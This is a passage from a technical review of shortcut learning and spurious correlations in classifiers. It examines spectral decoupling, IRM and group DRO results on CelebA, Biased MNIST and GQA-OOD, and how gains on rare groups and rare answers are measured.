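Later work has largely focused on margins rather than gradient starvation. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a linear task with 300 inputs in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. One input is the label, coded as +1 or −1. Another is a spurious feature ten times as large, which agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The rest are noise. A model trained with ERM on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy on the training set but less than 40% on the test set, even though the first input predicts the label perfectly.

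Cross-entropy training can lead to reliance on the spurious feature because, when some linear rule fits all the data, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution. This is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Reaching that margin takes a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the spurious one. The spurious feature gives the wrong answer on about 100 training examples, which the model can fit with the noise inputs. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a strong enough spurious feature and enough noise inputs, this combination needs smaller weights than any rule that relies more on the core feature.

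They also proved that equal margins have the opposite effect in this task. If there are fewer inputs than examples, any linear model that gives every training example the same positive margin uses the core feature alone. With so few noise inputs, the model can no longer even out the margins by memorising examples. SD scored 100% on the test data. Equal margins can explain this success, but the starvation theorem cannot, because it assumes that training examples are nearly unrelated, and many examples in this task are strongly alike.

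The result requires a core feature that completely determines the label. Hair colour in a photograph roughly meets this condition, but digit shape in Colored MNIST does not, because it predicts the wrong label a quarter of the time.

On real data, Puli and colleagues found that SD raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to 80.5%. It also raised it from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. When the researchers tuned SD and the baseline without group labels, the gains were 9.6 and 7.1 points. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the comparison doesn't include accuracy for the other groups, so any losses there are unknown. These runs used class-specific SD, which has a separate target for each class. More than 75% of the examples in each dataset belong to one class,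 and the researchers warn that using a single margin for all examples could lead a model to fit that class first and overfit the rest.

### What a stronger penalty changes

*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) puts theoretical limits on the margin explanation. It analyses a broad family of logit penalties in linear models, including spectral decoupling's squared penalty, and shows that all of them pull the margins towards one finite value. For normally distributed data, the weights then point in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, which favours features whose class averages lie far apart relative to their spread. In the paper's simulations, adding any penalty changed the direction of the weights abruptly, but increasing the penalty further hardly changed the direction and mainly affected the size of the weights.

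The weights from Fisher's rule do not depend on whether a feature will stay reliable. On the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, the rule gives colour 2.06 times the weight of shape, compared with 1.58 times for ERM. SD's ratio approaches 2.06 as λ grows.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved a similar limit for linear networks, in which SD's decision rule approaches that of squared error as λ increases. Squared error can itself favour a spurious feature when most training examples share that feature and the examples within each cluster vary. In a small experiment with four clusters of points and a nonlinear network, SD's boundary at λ = 1 had converged to the squared-error boundary. Lim and colleagues conclude that the drive towards a maximum margin is not the only cause of reliance on spurious features. Removing that cause by controlling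 the margin can therefore leave another in place.

A third study helps to predict when SD should work. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) showed that for a linear model on centred data, plain SD is the same as weight decay on whitened data. Whitening rescales the inputs so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Ordinary weight decay favours high-variance directions, because a small weight on them moves the logit a long way. Whitening, and therefore SD, removes that advantage.

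Holstege and colleagues tested whitening rather than spectral decoupling itself, by fitting a new last layer on the features of trained networks. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5 points higher than with the same procedure without whitening. It also rose on CelebA, and accuracy averaged equally over groups rose on both datasets. There was no significant change on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. The researchers suspect that this is not a high-variance feature. If so, removing the advantage that high-variance features have would not weaken it.

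Whitening is also risky because it enlarges every low-variance direction, including those that contain only noise. In simulations with about as many noise inputs as training examples, the basic form of whitening performed poorly because the model could use the enlarged noise to fit the labels. Correcting the variance estimates reduces this problem.

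## How are gains on frequent and infrequent classes measured separately?

Papers on spurious correlation use "minority" to mean a rare class, a rare group within a class that may itself be common, or a rare answer to one kind of question. A method can help one of these and harm another, so a gain for "the minority" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers measured and how.

### Rare classes, rare groups and rare answers

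A rare class has few training examples. Research on "long-tailed" data, in which a few classes supply most of the examples, usually sorts classes by their number of training examples. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, give the common split: head classes have more than 100, medium classes 20 to 100, and tail classes fewer than 20. Researchers then average accuracy within each part:

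tail accuracy = (1/number of tail classes) × Σ accuracy on each tail class

The cut-offs are a convention. *Bag of Tricks for Long-Tail Visual Recognition of Animal Species* (2022) counts every class with up to 100 training images as tail, so it puts a species with 50 images in the tail, while the common split would call it medium. Both schemes use absolute numbers, so blond people, the infrequent class in CelebA, would count as a head class under either because they have about 24,000 training images. Neither split would reveal a failure on blond men, who are a small part of that class.

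A rare group can exist even when no class is rare, as in MultiNLI. Its three classes are equal in size, so balancing them would change almost nothing.

In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs, a rare answer is unusual for its question, though it may be common overall. For example, "red" is the usual answer for the colour of a rose but an unusual one for the colour of a violet.

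*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that four standard benchmarks, including CelebA and Waterbirds, are imbalanced between classes or attributes as well as between groups. Balancing the data was competitive with specialised methods, so a gain on a rare group may come from better treatment of a rare class. Yang and colleagues separated these effects by sorting datasets by their main problem. Balancing the data for the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points where class imbalance dominated and by 8.1 points where spurious correlation did. It made no difference where the main problem was a rare attribute.

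A shortage of examples can also create spurious correlations. Wan and colleagues argue that the few photographs of a rare class often share a setting, such as the ocean in photographs of speedboats. They compared which image regions supported the predictions of two models, one trained on balanced data and one on long-tailed data. The regions agreed closely for frequent (head) classes and much less for rare (tail) classes. This evidence is indirect because it assumes that the balanced model relies on the object itself.

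### Measures over groups

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared ERM with seven other methods, using the same network and tuning procedure for all of them. One of the seven, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains a second network to rely on easy cues and gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong. On CelebA, LfF had these effects; the group shares come from *Mind the GAP* (2024):

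| Group | Share of data | ERM | LfF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 44% | 95.9% | 90.4% | −5.5 |
| Non-blond men | 41% | 99.3% | 96.0% | −3.3 |
| Blond women | 14% | 83.3% | 80.0% | −3.3 |
| Blond men | 1% | 42.8% | 46.1% | +3.3 |

LfF gained 3.3 points on blond men, the rare group, but lost about 2.9 points on blond people as a whole, the rare class, because blond women outnumber blond men by 14 to 1.

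Four measures condense such a table into one number. In the formulas, Acc_g is the accuracy on group g, |G| is the number of groups, and p_g is the group's share of the training data:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest Acc_g

mean per-group accuracy = (1/|G|) × Σ Acc_g

majority/minority difference = Acc_majority − Acc_minority

Acc(α) = Σ (p_g^α × Acc_g) / Σ p_g^α

The last is a family of weighted averages that Shrestha and colleagues introduced. At α = 0 every group counts equally, which gives the mean per-group accuracy. At α = 1 each group counts by its training frequency. Negative values favour small groups, and values above 1 exaggerate the imbalance in the training data. For the two CelebA models, with blond men as the minority and the plain average of the other three groups as the majority, the measures come out as follows:

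| Measure | ERM | LfF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 42.8% | 46.1% | +3.3 |
| Mean per-group accuracy, Acc(0) | 80.3% | 78.1% | −2.2 |
| Majority/minority difference | 50.0 points | 42.7 points | −7.3 |
| Acc(1) | 95.0% | 90.8% | −4.2 |
| Acc(−1) | 47.7% | 50.3% | +2.6 |

Shrestha and colleagues report a mean of 77.8% for LfF, but their four group accuracies average 78.1%. LfF does better than ERM on three of these measures and worse on two. For Acc(α), the ranking changes at about α = −0.4, so choosing α means deciding how much a rare group should matter.

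Worst-group accuracy measures only the group with the lowest accuracy. If a method raises one group from 60% to 90% and lowers another from 95% to 70%, worst-group accuracy rises by 10 points and does not reflect the second group's 25-point loss. The worst group can also differ between methods. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) therefore also reports accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples, which is the same for every method.

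Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure precision, the share of the model's "blond" predictions that are right. All members of a group have the same label, so accuracy on the group is recall, the share of its members that the model labels correctly. With the shares above, precision for "blond" falls from about 85% under ERM to 67% under LfF, even though worst-group accuracy rises. Yang and colleagues found that, across many models, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst. In medical diagnosis, low precision could mean that many healthy patients get a false positive.

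Mean per-group accuracy lets a gain in one group offset a loss in another, and the majority/minority difference can shrink because the model gets worse. Shrestha and colleagues built Biased MNIST, a test with ten digits and seven planted cues, and computed the difference for each cue. For background colour, ERM scored 70.3% on majority images and 39.1% on minority images, a difference of 31.2 points. RUBi, a method that uses labels for the cues, had a difference of only 1.3 points when it received labels for all seven, but its accuracies were 11.9% and 10.6%, about what guessing would give.

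When a method uses group labels, how the groups are defined also affects its training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested the same two methods with different groupings of the same data. Some groupings raised worst-group accuracy above the baseline and others lowered it.

### Macro F1

With many classes, researchers often report macro F1, which combines recall and precision. For each class, TP is the number of its examples that the model labels correctly, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other examples it wrongly assigns to the class:

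F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

macro F1 = (1/number of classes) × Σ F1 of each class

*WILDS* (2020) uses macro F1 as its main measure on iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset with more than 180 classes. Endangered species are rare by definition, so they have little effect on average accuracy, which mostly reflects common species and the roughly 35% of pictures with no animal. The two measures can rank methods differently. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) tested a method called Fish on this dataset and found accuracy 1% higher than with ERM but macro F1 1% lower. The paper suggests that Fish is worse at classifying rare species.

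A low F1 doesn't show whether a model misses a rare species or reports it too often. F1 also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. Suppose the set has 10 lynx and 1,000 deer, and the model recognises 8 lynx but also labels 10 deer as lynx. The F1 for lynx is 0.57. With 1,000 of each animal and the same error rates, it would be 0.88. Macro F1 scores from test sets with different class mixes are therefore hard to compare.

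### Head and tail answers in GQA-OOD

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, built GQA-OOD to measure accuracy on rare answers. It draws on GQA, a set of about 1.7 million automatically generated questions about real photographs, and selects the test questions in three steps:

1. Sort the questions into groups by type and main concept, such as the colours of bags.
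2. Keep only groups with uneven answers. The criterion is a normalised entropy below 0.9, where 1 would mean that all answers are equally frequent.
3. Within each group, assign an answer to the tail if its count is at most (1 + β) times the group's mean count per answer, with β = 0.2. The other answers are the head.

If a group has four answers with counts of 60, 25, 10 and 5, its normalised entropy is about 0.75, so the group is kept. The mean count is 25, which puts the cut-off at 1.2 × 25 = 30. The answers with counts of 25, 10 and 5 therefore fall in the tail, which covers 40 of the 100 questions. The rule classes all three answers as rare, although one of them is correct for a quarter of the group's questions.

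Because the rule applies within each group, an answer that is common overall can still be in the tail. In one benchmark example, the question is whether a shirt is brown or blue, and the correct answer, "brown", is a tail answer. Tail accuracy in GQA-OOD therefore differs from accuracy on classes that are rare across the whole dataset.

Kervadec and colleagues checked the measure by training the same network on two versions of GQA, the raw data and a smoothed, less uneven version. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 60.7% with the smoothed data and 59.8% with the raw data. The gap was larger for tail accuracy, at 45.4% against 41.9%, and larger still in the narrowest tail they tried, at 24.6% against 18.3%.

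Shrestha and colleagues report an average of head and tail accuracy for GQA-OOD, which can rise while one of the two falls. Kervadec and colleagues found that the model MCAN scored 53.4% on the head and 46.5% on the tail, while the model BAN4 scored 51.9% and 47.2%. MCAN's average is 0.4 points higher than BAN4's even though its tail accuracy is 0.7 points lower, but differences this small are within the variation between runs.

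An accuracy gain under an artificial shift in answer frequencies may not carry over to rare answers. VQA-CP2 is an older benchmark designed with different answer frequencies in its training and test sets. On VQA-CP2, the bias-reduction method LM raised a standard model's accuracy from 40.1% to 52.0%. On GQA-OOD, LM lowered the same model's tail accuracy from 42.1% to 32.2% and its head accuracy from 49.1% to 35.9%.

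### Small groups and single runs

Accuracy on a rare group is measured on few test examples. If the true accuracy is p and the group has n test examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the number of examples only halves the standard error. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) makes the same point about group averages in general and recommends caution with small groups.

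Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, count 1,749 blond men in CelebA, of whom 1,387 are in the training set and the other 362 are split between validation and testing. The accuracies that Shrestha and colleagues list for this group all match whole numbers out of 180, which implies a test group of about that size. LfF's gain of 3.3 points would then mean six more photographs classified correctly. The standard error of the ERM accuracy alone is about 3.7 points.

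Taking the minimum accuracy over groups biases the estimate downward. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on every group and each group has 100 test images. The measured worst-group accuracy would average about 76% with four groups and about 70% with a hundred, purely by chance. Mussard and colleagues, whose datasets have up to 400 groups each, propose tuning on the M worst groups instead of the single worst. This gave better final worst-group accuracy when there were many groups.

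Macro F1 has a similar problem, because a class with three test images counts as much as one with thousands. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that many iWildCam classes have 10 or fewer test images. The usual way to estimate uncertainty, recomputing the score on random resamples of the test set, can drop such classes entirely. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife cameras, muntjac and red squirrel had three test images each, taken in a single burst. Every model scored zero on both species, and each species was missing from 35–37% of resamples, which raised macro F1 in those resamples. One model scored 0.536, near the bottom of its 95% interval of 0.525 to 0.630.

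None of these calculations accounts for the randomness of training. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 69.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Shrestha and colleagues averaged three runs on Biased MNIST, but they trained each model only once on CelebA and GQA-OOD because of the computation required, so those results include no estimate of the variation between runs.

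## Do the methods help rare groups in face photographs, and who loses?

*Gradient Starvation* also tested SD on the CelebA hair-colour task. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the size of each group:

| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
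| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Non-blond images are 5.7 times as common as blond ones, and 24.2% of the women but only 2.0% of the men are blond. Blond men are therefore a rare group within a rare class. Given only that the person is a man, the log-odds that he is blond are ln(1,387/66,874), or −3.88. The class ratio accounts for 1.74 of that, or 45%, and gender for the rest. So a method could help blond men a good deal just by treating the two classes more equally, even if the model relied on gender as much as before.

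### The original result

The original experiment compared SD with ERM and with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in 2019. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over f: max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n_g examples in g

In practice, training gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's loss is high. This requires a gender label for every training image. All three methods used ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs:

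| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.61% | 40.35% |
| SD | 91.64% | 83.24% |
| Group DRO | 91.76% | 87.78% |

SD raised worst-group accuracy by 42.9 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points. It came within 4.5 points of group DRO.

### Separate targets for the two classes

This was not plain SD. *Gradient Starvation* used class-specific SD, which pulls each class towards its own target γ with its own strength λ. For an example of class c with margin m, the loss is

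log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (λ_c/2) × (m − γ_c)²

The paper writes the penalty in terms of the logit, but a positive target γ would then pull non-blond images to the blond side of zero, so the targets presumably apply to the margin. The settings were λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for non-blond images, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond ones. The search picked these four values for the best worst-group accuracy, which requires gender labels to compute, so SD relied on those labels for tuning, though not for training.

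The paper cites class imbalance as the reason for penalising the classes separately. It adds that this variant seemed to work better than plain SD on CelebA, but reports no accuracy for plain SD there.

The settings favour the answer "blond". By the same reasoning as for plain SD, the training margins should settle where σ(−m) = λ_c(m − γ_c), which is at about 1.9 for non-blond images and 4.0 for blond ones. These margins correspond to logits of −1.9 and +4.0, so the network would give an image halfway between the two classes a logit of about +1 and classify it as blond.

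### An independent test, group by group

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-18, a smaller network, and reported every group:

| Group | ERM | IRMv1 | SD | Group DRO | SD minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 99.3% | 99.1% | 96.4% | 91.2% | −2.9 |
| Non-blond women | 95.9% | 95.9% | 88.0% | 90.9% | −7.9 |
| Blond women | 83.3% | 83.6% | 96.6% | 92.1% | +13.3 |
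| Blond men | 42.8% | 40.6% | 73.3% | 80.0% | +30.5 |

When the two groups in each class are weighted equally, SD gained 21.9 points on blond people, the rarer class, and lost 5.4 on non-blond people, the more common one. IRMv1 changed the result for each class by no more than 1 point. When every test image is weighted equally, SD's gain on the blond class drops to 14.5 points, because nearly all blond people in the test set are women.

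Non-blond women lost the most. Compared with ERM, SD made about 385 fewer mistakes on blond people and about 990 more on non-blond people, about 770 of them on women. Overall accuracy fell by 3.0 points, as in the original experiment. The share of "blond" predictions that were correct fell from about 83% to 64%.

Each of these figures comes from a single run. SD's gain on blond men is 55 photographs out of 180, far more than sampling error would explain, while IRMv1's loss on the same group is only four photographs. SD's gain was about 12 points smaller than in the original experiment. This difference could have several causes, because Shrestha and colleagues used a different network and re-tuned only the strengths, keeping the original targets.

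The IRMv1 result is weak evidence against IRM because the test used the four groups as environments. Each environment then contains a single class, and the best classifier for it always predicts that class. Comparing such environments can't show whether the relation between gender and hair colour is unstable. The penalty also nearly vanishes for any network that classifies its training images correctly and confidently, since larger logits would barely lower the loss. IRMv1 should therefore give a result close to ERM's.

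Other tests of IRM on CelebA don't show a clear gain either. In *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), worst-group accuracy was 86.9% for IRM and 88.1% for ERM. On CelebA+, a harder version, IRM scored 75.4% and ERM 71.7%, a difference within the reported variation. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) lists 77.8% for IRM and 87.2% for group DRO. IRM's score would be a large gain over an ERM model at 40% but a loss against one at 88%. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) added attributes such as eyeglasses to split CelebA into 32 groups, and IRM's worst-group accuracy was only 40.0%. It fell to 26.6% when the training data left out one group.

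### Does SD just rebalance the classes?

SD raised accuracy on both blond groups and lowered it on both non-blond groups. A model that predicted "blond" more often would show the same pattern. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods they tested on CelebA shift predictions towards one class or the other without learning the actual signal.

The group accuracies allow a rough check. Each one can be converted into the log-odds that the model answers "blond" for that group. The difference between women and men with the same hair label then measures how much gender still matters:

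| Method | Gender gap, non-blond | Gender gap, blond | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| IRMv1 | 1.55 | 2.01 | 1.78 |
| SD | 1.30 | 2.34 | 1.82 |
| Group DRO | 0.04 | 1.07 | 0.55 |

By this measure, SD left the average influence of gender almost unchanged, while group DRO removed most of it. SD raised the log-odds of predicting "blond" by 1.2 to 1.7 in all four groups. Adding 1.5 to the ERM log-odds in every group would give accuracies of 77% on blond men, 96% on blond women, 84% on non-blond women and 97% on non-blond men, compared with SD's actual 73%, 97%, 88% and 96%. The calculation uses only one run per method, but it fits the rebalancing explanation well.

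The settings in this test support the same conclusion. The search ended at λ = 10 for both classes, more than 100 times the original strengths. At that strength the penalty outweighs the cross-entropy, and training comes close to regressing the logit onto −0.44 for non-blond images and +2.5 for blond ones. An ambiguous image with probability p of being blond then gets a logit of about −0.44(1 − p) + 2.5p, which is positive once p exceeds 15%. Blond people make up 14.9% of the training images, so this is almost exactly the threshold of a classifier that gives the two classes equal weight. With the original strengths, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 50%, so any tilt in the original experiment would have to come from the unequal margins on images the network had fitted.

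*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. Seo and Han took trained ERM models and multiplied each class's score by a constant chosen on validation images with gender labels. This shifts the threshold for classifying hair as blond but cannot change which features the network uses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 82.8%, about what SD reached in the original experiment. With constants chosen for mean per-group accuracy instead, that measure rose from 77.7% to 91.2%, compared with 88.6% for SD in the test by Shrestha and colleagues, which also used ResNet-18.

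Balancing the classes during training has given less consistent results. The usual options are to draw or weight examples so that both classes count equally (reweighting), or to discard non-blond images until the classes are the same size (subsampling). These are the worst-group accuracies from four studies:

| Study | Network | ERM | Class balancing | SD | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Starvation* | ResNet-50 | 40.4% | – | 83.2% | 87.8% |
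| Shrestha and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 42.8% | – | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* | ResNet-50 | 79.7% | 82.9% reweighted, 79.9% subsampled | – | 86.9% |
| Seo and Han | ResNet-18 | 34.5% | 70.6% reweighted, 65.7% subsampled | – | 88.4% |

Arjovsky, who led the IRM paper, and Pezeshki, who led the SD paper, both worked on *Simple data balancing*. Its ERM baseline scores about twice as high as the other ERM baselines. The study tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and used worst-group accuracy on validation images to choose among them and to decide when to stop training. Reweighting the classes then added 3.2 points, less than the standard deviation of the ERM runs (3.7 points). The reweighted models came within half a point of SD's original 83.2%. Comparisons across studies are loose, but against this thoroughly tuned ERM baseline,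 SD's gain would be about 4 points instead of 43.

LaBonte and colleagues explain why the effect of class balancing depends on how it is done. Reweighting shows the network the same 1,387 blond men repeatedly, and in long training runs the network overfits to them. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA then fell to no better than without balancing, though well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent this. Subsampling did better, reaching 74.1%, and it keeps every blond man while raising the group's share of the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, subsampling does harm because it discards some of the few landbirds on water. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* found a similar benefit from balancing classes when refitting only a network's last layer. Averaged over four datasets, this gave 94% of the worst-group accuracy of a method that balances the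 groups, compared with 76% without class balancing.

Rebalancing probably does not explain all of SD's gains, since the classes in Colored MNIST are about equal in size and plain SD still gained 44.7 points there. It also does not account for all of group DRO's advantage on CelebA, where group DRO scored 5.6 points higher than the rescaled ERM models of Seo and Han.

Hair colour is also a poor test of where the boundary between blond and non-blond should lie. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong. *SpurLens* (2025) tested Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, on hair colour without training it for the task. The model classified 96.6% of blond men correctly but only 74.8% of non-blond women, and in many of the disputed photographs the hair colour was ambiguous even to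 people. Some of the "errors" that a method adds or removes by shifting the boundary may therefore be disagreements about what counts as blond.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A clean test needs equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, with hair colour strongly linked to gender. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on another method for reducing spurious correlation, describes a suitable subset of CelebA. The subset's training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. This leaves no class imbalance to correct, and predicting "blond" more often would help blond men at the expense of non-blond women, who are just as rare in this subset.

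The experiment would train ERM and SD on this subset with the same network and tuning effort, and SD would use the same target and strength for both classes. If SD beat ERM on both rare groups, rebalancing could not be the reason. If SD helped neither group, or helped one only by hurting the other, rebalancing would be the more likely explanation for the original CelebA result. The subset has only 100 test images per group, so the standard error would be about 4 points at 80% accuracy, and the comparison would need a larger test set or a large effect.

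A second test, possible with the full dataset, is to shift the boundaries of trained ERM and SD models through their whole range and compare the best trade-offs each model achieves. Seo and Han made this kind of comparison on CelebA without SD, summarising each method's trade-offs as an area, where higher is better. ERM scores 83.0, group DRO 87.3, LfF 74.1, and Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, 77.3. Before any shift, LfF and Just Train Twice beat ERM's worst-group accuracy by 21 and 41 points respectively, but both do worse than ERM when the boundary can be shifted for every method.

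## Do the gains survive many classes and many hidden cues?

CelebA has two classes and one well-known cue, but many real tasks have hundreds of classes and several unlabelled cues. Shrestha and colleagues therefore included two harder datasets, Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD, in their 2021 comparison. On these, neither SD nor IRMv1 beat ERM by more than 2.4 points, and IRMv1 lost up to 20 points when there were many environments.

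The researchers searched the same learning rates and weight decays for every method, then tuned the settings specific to each. They kept the version of each method with the highest mean accuracy across groups on validation data.

### Ten digits and seven cues

Each Biased MNIST image is a grid of nine cells, one of which contains the digit to recognise. The seven cues are the background colour, the digit's colour and position, the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells, and the type and colour of a texture. Each digit has its own usual value for each cue, such as a particular background colour. That value appears in 70% of the digit's training images, and nine other values share the remaining 30%. In the test set, all ten values are equally likely, so the cues carry no information about the digit.

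Mean per-group accuracy over three runs was 42.0% for ERM, 41.3% for SD and 38.7% for IRMv1. IRMv1 needs environments, so Shrestha and colleagues gave it labels for one cue at a time and averaged the results over the seven cues. The next table gives majority and minority accuracy for each cue, and its IRMv1 column shows the result when that cue was labelled.

| Cue | ERM | SD | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
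| Background colour | 70.3% / 39.1% | 69.5% / 38.3% | 66.0% / 35.0% |
| Digit colour | 74.6% / 38.7% | 71.2% / 38.1% | 72.3% / 37.8% |
| Digit position | 48.3% / 41.6% | 46.3% / 40.9% | 42.9% / 37.8% |
| Distractor shape | 69.2% / 39.2% | 72.2% / 38.0% | 69.3% / 35.2% |
| Distractor colour | 68.9% / 39.4% | 72.1% / 38.1% | 69.1% / 36.6% |
| Texture type | 69.4% / 39.1% | 71.1% / 38.0% | 66.2% / 34.3% |
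| Texture colour | 65.2% / 39.7% | 70.5% / 38.2% | 63.6% / 36.0% |
| Average difference | 27.0 points | 29.0 points | 28.1 points |

Both methods scored below ERM on the minority images for all seven cues, SD by 0.6 to 1.5 points and IRMv1 by 0.9 to 4.8 points. Neither method narrowed the average difference in score between majority and minority images.

LfF did better on this dataset, reaching 56.6%, although it had lowered mean per-group accuracy on CelebA. For background colour, it raised minority accuracy from 39.1% to 55.4% and left majority accuracy about the same.

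The difference for digit position is small under every method, probably because an ordinary convolutional network has little access to an object's position. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply coordinates, this difference rose from 2–9 points to 11–26 points. A network's design therefore partly determines which cues it relies on.

SD's settings partly explain why its results were similar to ERM's. The researchers tried penalty strengths λ from 0.001 to 100 and selected 0.001, the weakest, on both Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD. In the two-class formula for SD, this λ lets margins grow to about 5.2, a confidence of 99.5%, so the penalty barely restrains the network. Stronger penalties presumably did worse in validation. The researchers also used a single target for all classes, because it was unclear how to choose class-specific targets when there were many classes. They therefore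 did not test the class-specific variant, which did well on CelebA, on these two datasets.

IRMv1 had the same problem as on CelebA. Each of its environments contained only one class, because the environments were groups of examples that shared both a digit and a cue value.

The invariance penalty was also very weak. Shrestha and colleagues describe a search over weights from 1 to 10,000, but they list a final weight of 0.01 for Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD. On the original Colored MNIST, the weight must exceed about 62 before the penalty favours the shape model over the best model that uses both cues. The Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD results therefore provide little evidence about what a strong invariance penalty would do.

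### Rare answers to questions about photographs

GQA-OOD has 1,833 possible answers and splits its questions into a head and a tail by how common the answer is for that kind of question. Averaged over head and tail, ERM reached 44.8% accuracy and SD reached 46.9% without any group labels. However, Shrestha and colleagues trained each model only once and tuned it on a tenth of the training questions, so the 2.1-point gain could be due to chance.

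We also can't tell from the average which answers gained. An appendix figure plots accuracy on rare ("tail") answers alone, for several definitions of the tail. Shrestha and colleagues describe the methods that need no cue labels, including SD, as close to or above ERM here. That makes a large loss on rare answers unlikely, but doesn't establish that rare answers gained more than common ones.

Some of the methods need labelled groups, so the researchers tried four ways of dividing the questions into groups. A "question type" in the table is a broad category such as colours or objects, and a "local group" combines a type with the question's main concept.

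| Groups | Number | IRMv1 | Group DRO | Group upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and tail | 2 | 47.2% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| Question types | 115 | 40.4% | 10.8% | 26.4% |
| Answers | 1,833 | 35.8% | 28.6% | 26.0% |
| Local groups | 133,328 | 33.8% | 19.4% | 24.2% |

With head and tail as its two environments, IRMv1 scored 2.4 points above ERM, the largest gain in this comparison. This division suits IRM well because both environments are large and contain many different answers, and guessing the usual answer works in only one of them. But it also gives the method privileged information, because the head and tail labels depend on the correct answer and the final score uses the same split.

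With the other three divisions, IRMv1 scored between 4.4 and 11.0 points below ERM. In their overall comparison, Shrestha and colleagues report 39.3% for IRMv1 on GQA-OOD. This is the average over all four divisions, so it doesn't show that whether IRMv1 beats ERM depends on the choice of environments.

### Why many small environments cause trouble

The IRMv1 penalty is the square of a derivative, which training has to estimate separately for each environment. On Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD, each batch had 128 examples from at most 16 randomly chosen environments. With 16 environments, each supplies about eight examples. If the derivative varies between examples with variance σ², and training squares the average over n of them, then

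expected estimate = true penalty + σ²/n

For the model that matches the pooled statistics of Colored MNIST, the true penalty is about 0.0034 per environment and σ² is about 0.31. With eight examples, the second term, σ²/n, is 0.039, more than ten times the true penalty. The two terms would be equal at about 90 examples per environment. Multiplying estimates from two separate batches, as the original method does, removes the upward bias but leaves the random scatter.

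More training does not fully solve this problem if the environments are tiny. The balanced version of GQA, on which GQA-OOD is built, has about 1.7 million questions, or fewer than 13 on average for each of the 133,328 local groups. A network can memorise a group that small, which makes the derivative small whether or not the model relies on a spurious feature.

Still, noise in the penalty is probably not the main reason for the losses on GQA-OOD, because the penalty had a weight of only 0.01. Group upweighting has no such penalty and did even worse with many groups. All three methods in the table give small groups much more influence than their share of the data. When the groups are answers, for example, an answer that is correct for a handful of questions counts as much as "yes". The network is then trained on a very different mix of questions from the one it is tested on.

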